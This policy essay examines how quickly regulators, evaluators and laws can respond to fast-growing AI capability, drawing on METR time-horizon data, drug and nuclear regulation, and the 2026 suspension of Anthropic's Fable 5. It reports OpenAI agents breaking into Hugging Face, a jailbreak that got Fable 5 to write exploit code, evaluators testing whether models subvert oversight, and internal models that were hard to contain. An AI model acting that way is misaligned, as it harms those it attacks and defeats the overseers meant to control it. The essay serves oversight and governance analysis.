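Something that doubles every four months grows about a thousandfold in forty months. An emergency order can be far quicker, as in June 2026, when the United States acted within hours.

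### How fast AI capability doubles

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours.

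METR previously estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, which would allow an overseer about ten months of delay. After METR revised its set of tasks, the commentary *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, which cuts the allowable delay to 5.2 months. The amendment to the AI Act would have been fast enough under the older estimate but not under the newer one.

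The commentary predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but later evidence suggests it sped up. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that scores on Anthropic's AECI benchmark had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI itself had probably caused much of the speed-up, though it had no decisive evidence. AECI and the time horizon are different measures, so the speed-up may not apply exactly to the growth rate in the equation. If that rate also rose 1.9-fold, an allowance of 5.8 months would fall to about 3.

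*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The delay bound depends only on the growth rate, so this kind of error barely affects it. However, METR may have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

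A more basic problem is that the number may not measure anything that grows exponentially. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues further that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. If that's right, AI capability has no single doubling time, and a regulator has to track something with a real unit, such as money stolen in cyberattacks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, so overseers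 will take longer to notice changes while the delay they can tolerate shrinks.

### Where the equation is too strict

Engineers can get round the bound by having the overseer predict what x will be when the correction arrives and respond to that prediction instead of an old measurement. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) shows that, for a linear system whose behaviour is known, some feedback of this kind works however long the delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues extend the method to systems whose behaviour changes over time and where the overseer has only a few sensors, so it must estimate even the present state.

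But forecasting errors also compound. With a doubling time of 4 months and a delay of 40 months, the forecaster multiplies the current figure by 1,024. If growth turns out 10% faster, the true factor is 2,048, and if it turns out 1.9 times as fast, the factor is more than half a million. A forecast can therefore extend the delay a legislature can tolerate by some months, but probably not by several years.

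Setting a limit in advance avoids the problem more completely. A parliament does not have to meet each time a car goes too fast, because it has already set the speed limit and the police only have to enforce it. Such a rule can take years to write without causing harm, as long as it is ready before anyone reaches the limit. After that, the only delay that matters is the time it takes to detect a breach and respond.

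The equation also assumes that harm grows as fast as capability, but it may grow more slowly. If harm grows as the fourth root of capability, a 4-month doubling time for capability becomes a 16-month doubling time for harm, and the overseer can take up to 23 months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives some reason to think that real use lags in this way. At 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

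Those figures are about useful work in messy surroundings, though. For some harmful tasks, even a low success rate matters a great deal, because a person can try many times and needs to succeed only once. This kind of harm can rise sharply after a small gain in capability. A government might reasonably accept a two-year delay in responding to changes in office work, but almost none in responding to help with a biological weapon.

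### Matching only what gets through

An overseer can be quick enough and still have too few responses available. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set out the "law of requisite variety" in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different states something can take. Suppose a regulator faces 12 kinds of disturbance with 3 possible responses, and no response produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 12 ÷ 3 = 4. It would need 12 responses to guarantee a single good outcome.

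Ashby's law counts only the disturbances that reach whatever the regulator is protecting. It therefore does not prove that officials cannot control anything cleverer than they are, even though a capable AI can do more different things than a ministry can plan for. Ashby's example was the tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to almost nothing before they reach the animal, so it doesn't need a separate response to each attacker.

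Criminals might use AI to write ten thousand different messages to a bank's customers. If the bank holds every large transfer to a new account for a day and calls the customer, it can stop many of these frauds without reading any of the messages. Honest customers have to wait too, however. The bank also has to know all the routes by which money can leave, and an intelligent attacker will look for one it forgot. Overseeing these routes is a smaller job than matching an AI's full range of behaviour, but it is still hard if the routes are numerous or unknown.

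### Overseeing somebody who knows more

The people who know the routes are often the ones an overseer is supposed to watch. Economists study this situation in principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, relies on an agent, such as its manager, who knows more about the work and has somewhat different aims. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides the resulting "agency costs" into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on proving good faith, and the loss that remains anyway. The usual remedies are paying for results, auditing, and letting agents compete. None of them requires the principal to be as able as the agent, so shareholders can employ engineers.

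In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions and complain, and it steps in when somebody raises the alarm. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting its duty because it patrolled so little. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members sensibly prefer alarms, because other people do most of the monitoring and because members who patrol waste time on conduct that bothers nobody.

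If a violation starts at a random time, an annual inspection finds it six months later on average, which is already longer than the 5.8 months that a 4-month doubling time allows. A fire alarm can go off the same day, but only if somebody notices the harm and is free to report it. Fire alarms work well for pollution in a river that people fish in, but much less well for a laboratory accident, because the first sign that outsiders see may be the catastrophe itself. When a company uses a model only internally, the people who could raise the alarm are mostly its employees.

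Researchers also disagree about whether agency costs grow with the agent's ability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that increasingly capable systems might gradually leave people with little control over the future. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), read this as a prediction of enormous agency costs and objected that the economic literature does not support it. Agents do earn "rents", meaning more than the minimum needed to get them to do the job, but Hanson saw no general result that smarter agents take so much that their principals end up worse off.

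*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, 2020) reviewed the principal-agent literature and concluded that it settles little about AI risk either way. Economists have rarely modelled an agent far more capable than its principal, and their results often depend on details of their assumptions. They also generally assume that somebody will enforce the contract. This assumption is probably the crucial one for AI, because paying for results and auditing both stop working once the principal can no longer withhold payment or act on the audit.

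### Rules that people write slowly and machines apply at once

Since the crash of October 1987, stock exchanges have had circuit breakers, rules set in advance that halt trading when prices fall by a fixed amount. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Much of the trading was automatic, and no official could have followed it. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip, because its lowest threshold was a fall of 10%. But at 2:45 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of the two US market regulators, describes the sequence.

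Five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic pauses for individual stocks. Tighter rules for the whole market took effect in April 2013. They stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and they end the day's trading at 20%. In March 2020, falls of 7% stopped trading on four days. Officials took almost three years to write and introduce the market-wide rules, but the exchanges' computers applied them almost immediately when the index fell far enough.

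A badly chosen threshold can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. Both were triggered on the first trading day and again three days later, when the market closed after less than half an hour. Investors apparently rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and the regulator suspended the scheme that week.

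Exchanges also have two advantages that AI regulators lack. A share price is a public number that everyone accepts, and every trade passes through an exchange that can refuse it. An AI company could promise to pause training when a test score passes some level, but somebody would have to find a score that tracks the danger, and outsiders would need to be able to see it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

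In autumn 2026 two companies began letting outside evaluators in. Until recently, external evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them. Evaluators also can't tell from testing the model alone whether the company's monitors cover everything the company runs. In the equation, having evaluators inside the company shortens the delay in noticing.

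Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that it would give a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

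METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the 1.9-fold estimate, followed three weeks later. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore learned of the acceleration quickly but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The report still served as a warning, and within two weeks some people in the field were calling for new regulation.

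In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a narrower task.

| Evaluator | Where and for how long | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like access | Redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, to see whether models try to subvert oversight | Redactions; information from staff needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation |
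| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR | OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions from its largest reinforcement learning run | Access only to the agreed run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms differ in ways that affect how much an outsider could learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access, although Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats an evaluator's right to explain its limits as essential.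 These rights are valuable because readers who know what an evaluator could not see can discount its conclusion accordingly.

Critics think the OpenAI programme falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. That makes it harder for insiders to warn the assessors, and three OpenAI safety employees had already lost their jobs that autumn. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the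 arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

Publication takes time as well. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix the problems they find before the findings are published. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it leaves everyone outside the company waiting. If Apollo's full assessment takes four months and the danger doubles every four months, a government that first learns of a problem at the end of the assessment has less than two months left to decide and enforce.

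None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is at least closer to the people who decide. A regulator who wanted to act on the public version might find that the evidence it needed had been redacted.

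## Approval before release, prohibition after it, and emergency orders

An evaluator who finds something alarming still needs someone with the power to act on it. The law's default determines whether people can use the product while that person decides. If people may sell a product until an authority bans it, official delay lets sales continue. Under prior approval, nobody may sell or use the product until an authority allows it, so delay keeps it off the market.

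Medicines in the United States could at first be sold without prior approval. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes the case of Clark Stanley, who sold a snake-oil liniment. A 1906 law set labelling rules for medicines, but government chemists didn't test Stanley's product until 1916. They found it was mostly mineral oil, and he paid a $20 fine.

Prior approval also changes who is harmed by delay. A product's danger cannot grow during review if nobody is using it, but the people it would have helped have to wait. Suppose one new product in ten is harmful, and a harmful one does 20 times as much damage in a month as a good one does good. Leaving every product on sale during a month's review then causes an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of harm per product, while holding them all back forgoes an average of 0.9 units of benefit, so waiting is better. If a harmful product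 does only 5 times as much damage, the average harm falls to 0.5 units, and it is better to sell first and ban later. The case for waiting is stronger when the harm cannot be undone.

### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The agency assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a company had to apply and show that its drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. Kelsey thought the safety data were thin. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the 60 days started again. She did this for more than a year while the company complained to her superiors.

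Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The approval requirement was an effective constraint, because Merrell was able and eager to sell the drug, and companies in countries with weaker rules had done so. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. She objected because the evidence was poor, and later noticed a report of nerve damage. If the law had required her to prove harm before blocking the drug, the proof would have come too late.

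Even so, thalidomide reached American patients. Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called testing, which the law barely regulated. In October 1962 Congress ended automatic approval when the FDA did not act, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the new law passed, and he argued that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, though the decline there was smaller, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall.

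Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards. On balance the fees seem to have been worthwhile. They also show that a government can shorten the delay without giving up prior approval.

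Regulators lose much of their leverage over a company once they approve its product. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

### When approval goes too far

Nuclear reactors are the usual example of too much control. An American utility used to need one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could pay for a reactor and then be refused the licence. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, local and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed without selling power commercially. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later began offering a combined licence, but approval remained slow. NuScale, which designs small reactors,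 applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023, after spending more than $500 million on the application.

Critics argue that the commission gets blamed for accidents but not for the coal smoke people breathe when nobody builds a reactor, so its officials have a strong incentive to ask for one more study. I find this persuasive, but it does not explain everything that happened to the industry. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the early 1970s, and borrowing became expensive. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their licence in four years, but the first took another eleven to enter service. Regulation may account for some of those eleven years, since inspectors' requirements can slow construction, but much of the trouble was bad management.

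In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power, and a 2025 executive order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. Critics complain that a bureaucracy controlled reactors too tightly, but nobody in the dispute thinks reactors are too weak to be dangerous.

### Should frontier AI need a licence?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, in which the regulator uses a company's test results to decide whether it may proceed. Each power strengthens the other, because companies test carefully when a sale depends on it. A drug company also expects to earn most from its newest products, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will review them. That incentive should be at least as strong for AI companies, whose customers switch models within weeks.

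The two authors doubt that the other conditions hold for frontier AI, though they say that policy could create some of them.

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule | A model that its maker or its customers can keep modifying |
| Measurable risks | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Some harms that nobody has seen or imagined |
| Visible testing | Companies register trials before they start | Companies document their tests inconsistently |
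| Visible development | Hard to sell a new drug unnoticed | Large training runs need conspicuous data centres, but modifications may not |

Measuring risk looks like the hardest problem. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to make a model misbehave with the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Supervision is also thinly staffed. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while METR's team at Anthropic has six people. But few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator can more easily tell which ones to watch.

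Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, oppose requiring approval before AI products reach the market. Libertarian critics generally prefer lawsuits and self-regulation. Carpenter and Ezell answer that approval coexists with lawsuits in medicine and elsewhere, so a country can use both.

Some of the pressure for a licence now comes from the industry. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices are no longer enough. He proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government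 could block or reverse a release that presented unacceptable risks, subject to protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Amodei wants the opposite for medicine. He estimates that drug regulation usually takes seven to eight years and fears that it will delay many good AI-designed drugs. The two positions are consistent if he expects the share of harmful drugs to fall while the damage a bad AI model can do rises. But his company has an interest in both, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A compute threshold would exempt small developers, but it would not help a company just large enough to cross it.

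### Four days from release to shutdown

The government used a power of this kind two days after Amodei's essay, without the process he had asked for. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners to use in defending software. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

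Officials learned of a problem partly by luck. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday during a call with the White House about something else. This was the kind of fire alarm Congress relies on, except that Jassy had not planned to raise it. He spoke to the Treasury secretary the same day.

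At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody by about 10 p.m.

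Officials therefore took about a day to decide and less than five hours to enforce the decision, well within the few months the control equation allows. They were fast largely because they skipped the usual procedures.

### An export that stays at home

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

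Users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas his order covered foreigners from every country. The government's best reply to these objections is probably that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Anthropic itself has warned about this.

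Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". One company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later. An agency can evidently stop a product for weeks under a doubtful reading of the law if the company would rather comply and negotiate than fight.

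### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In *They screwed us* (2026), Axios reported that a source close to the company denied that it had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

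Anthropic later tested the claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom the company had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response to the report seemed disproportionate.

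If Anthropic's tests are right, the order constrained the company but did little to constrain attackers, who could have used another model. But officials may have had a broader worry, since they had been uneasy for weeks about how many organisations abroad could use Anthropic's Mythos models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

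The partial easing fits that explanation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it had the stronger safeguards. This makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to know who was using the models than if the jailbreak was their only concern.

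The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. The default had been reversed during those 18 days, so Anthropic was the side that needed a quick decision.

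### Secrecy, vague standards and favouritism

Lutnick's letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent him twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had used, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Other companies would have needed the answers to avoid the same treatment. After the models returned, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody yet knew what had made them too dangerous or what had made them safe enough.

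The suspicion of favouritism came from an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using them. The defence secretary celebrated the June order. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, which would be a legitimate reason for treating Anthropic differently. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so Anthropic was not the only target. But without published standards, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted out of security concerns or hostility to the company.

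Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before Congress in July. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and had needed no review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Asked why a company would volunteer, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". The June order he defended thus gave the voluntary scheme some of the force of prior approval, though no law specifies when the government must approve.

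The order worked because Anthropic had American offices, served both models from computers it controlled, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this would help against a developer in another country or a criminal with a copy of the weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) observes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The order also did not forbid Anthropic to train a stronger model, although it hindered that work by locking foreign staff out of the current ones.

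### Subpoenas in October

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has taken a slower route, an investigation that began in the summer. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) describe the demands, which reportedly covered safeguards and privacy policies as well as the incidents. On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

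This procedure gives companies a chance to respond, which the June order did not. But they can keep selling their models while the commission investigates, and they have released several new ones since the summer. The investigation may still change what they do. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design, and a company about to sell shares has reason to settle such matters early.

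### Models that nobody releases

All these powers apply most clearly when a company offers a model to customers. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was using a model called "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to sell.

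By November the gap had become more worrying. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

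Drug law offers little guidance on AI models that have not been released. A drug that fails to win approval earns its maker nothing, and Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that somebody will seize it for another use. An unreleased model can still write the company's code and help build its successor, and thieves can copy it. Strict release rules might make matters worse if companies respond by keeping their most capable models internal, where customers and outside researchers cannot find their flaws.

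Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for a large training run or for the operation of a large data centre. That would cover a model like Model 2, but officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. They would know how much computing power the company plans to use but not what the model will be able to do.

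## Chokepoints in nuclear technology, cryptography and DNA synthesis

Regulators who know only how much computing power a company plans to use would be less handicapped if nobody could do without that power. Nuclear inspectors do not need to understand a bomb's design, because every design needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Such an input is called a chokepoint, and advocates of controls on AI chips hope that chips are one too.

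A good chokepoint is an input that meets five conditions. It must be necessary, so nobody can build the technology without it. It must be scarce. Officials must be able to detect people making, moving or storing it. It should come from few suppliers, because a government can supervise a few firms far more easily than thousands. And it must be hard to replace, so a buyer who is refused cannot switch to something else in time. Steel is necessary for tanks and hard to replace, but so many firms sell it that rationing it would not stop a country from building tanks.

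A good chokepoint lets a slow institution ignore most technical change. The first atomic bombs weighed more than four tonnes each, and by 1970 a single American missile carried three far smaller warheads. Inspectors could ignore these advances because the new weapons still needed the same materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, still treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, a figure from the 1970s. Critics think the figure is too high, but the error does not grow quickly. In the control equation, the growth rate that matters becomes the speed at which people find new ways to get the input, the only kind of progress officials still have to follow.

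| Test | Fissile material for nuclear weapons | Strong encryption | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary? | Yes, for every design | Needs only mathematics and an ordinary computer | Yes for some routes to a dangerous pathogen, but not all |
| Scarce? | Yes, though less so since the gas centrifuge | No, copies are free | Cheap to buy, harder to make |
| Detectable? | Large plants are, small centrifuge plants hardly | No | Yes when customers order it, hardly when they make it themselves |
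| Few suppliers? | Yes | No | Fairly few |
| Hard to replace? | Yes | No | Less so as benchtop machines improve |

### Why bomb material is hard to make

Fissile material is material whose atoms can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) both judged that making it is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves the same way in ordinary chemical reactions and is only about 1% heavier, so a plant has to separate the two by repeatedly exploiting that small difference in weight. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from dangerously radioactive spent fuel.

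The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Nobody could have hidden such a plant for long from a government looking for it, and few countries could have afforded one. In 1946 fissile material passed all five tests.

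### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations an American plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

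*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews explanations for the plan's failure. Historians blame the start of the Cold War, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Another study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was understandable, since the United States would have kept its bombs during the transition and its scientists would have kept their knowledge afterwards. The chokepoint was about as strong as a chokepoint can be, but the two strongest states could not agree on who should control it.

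### The treaty, the inspectors and the exporters

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, required much less. Five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate about disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

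IAEA safeguards, export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty now support one another. Suppose a government that wants to build a bomb in secret takes uranium from a plant it has declared to the IAEA. Safeguards require it to account for that material, and inspectors check its accounts with measurements, seals and cameras. They aim to notice within a month if enough unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb has disappeared. The government may therefore prefer to build a second plant that it never declares, but it then needs equipment that export controls are supposed to stop foreign firms from selling to it. If it leaves the treaty and builds openly, other states at least know what it is doing.

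The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test of 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each applies them through its own licensing system. A 2011 letter from the group's chairman, which the IAEA (2012) circulated, lists more than 40 member governments, including China and Russia. That is still far fewer than the number of countries that might want to buy such goods.

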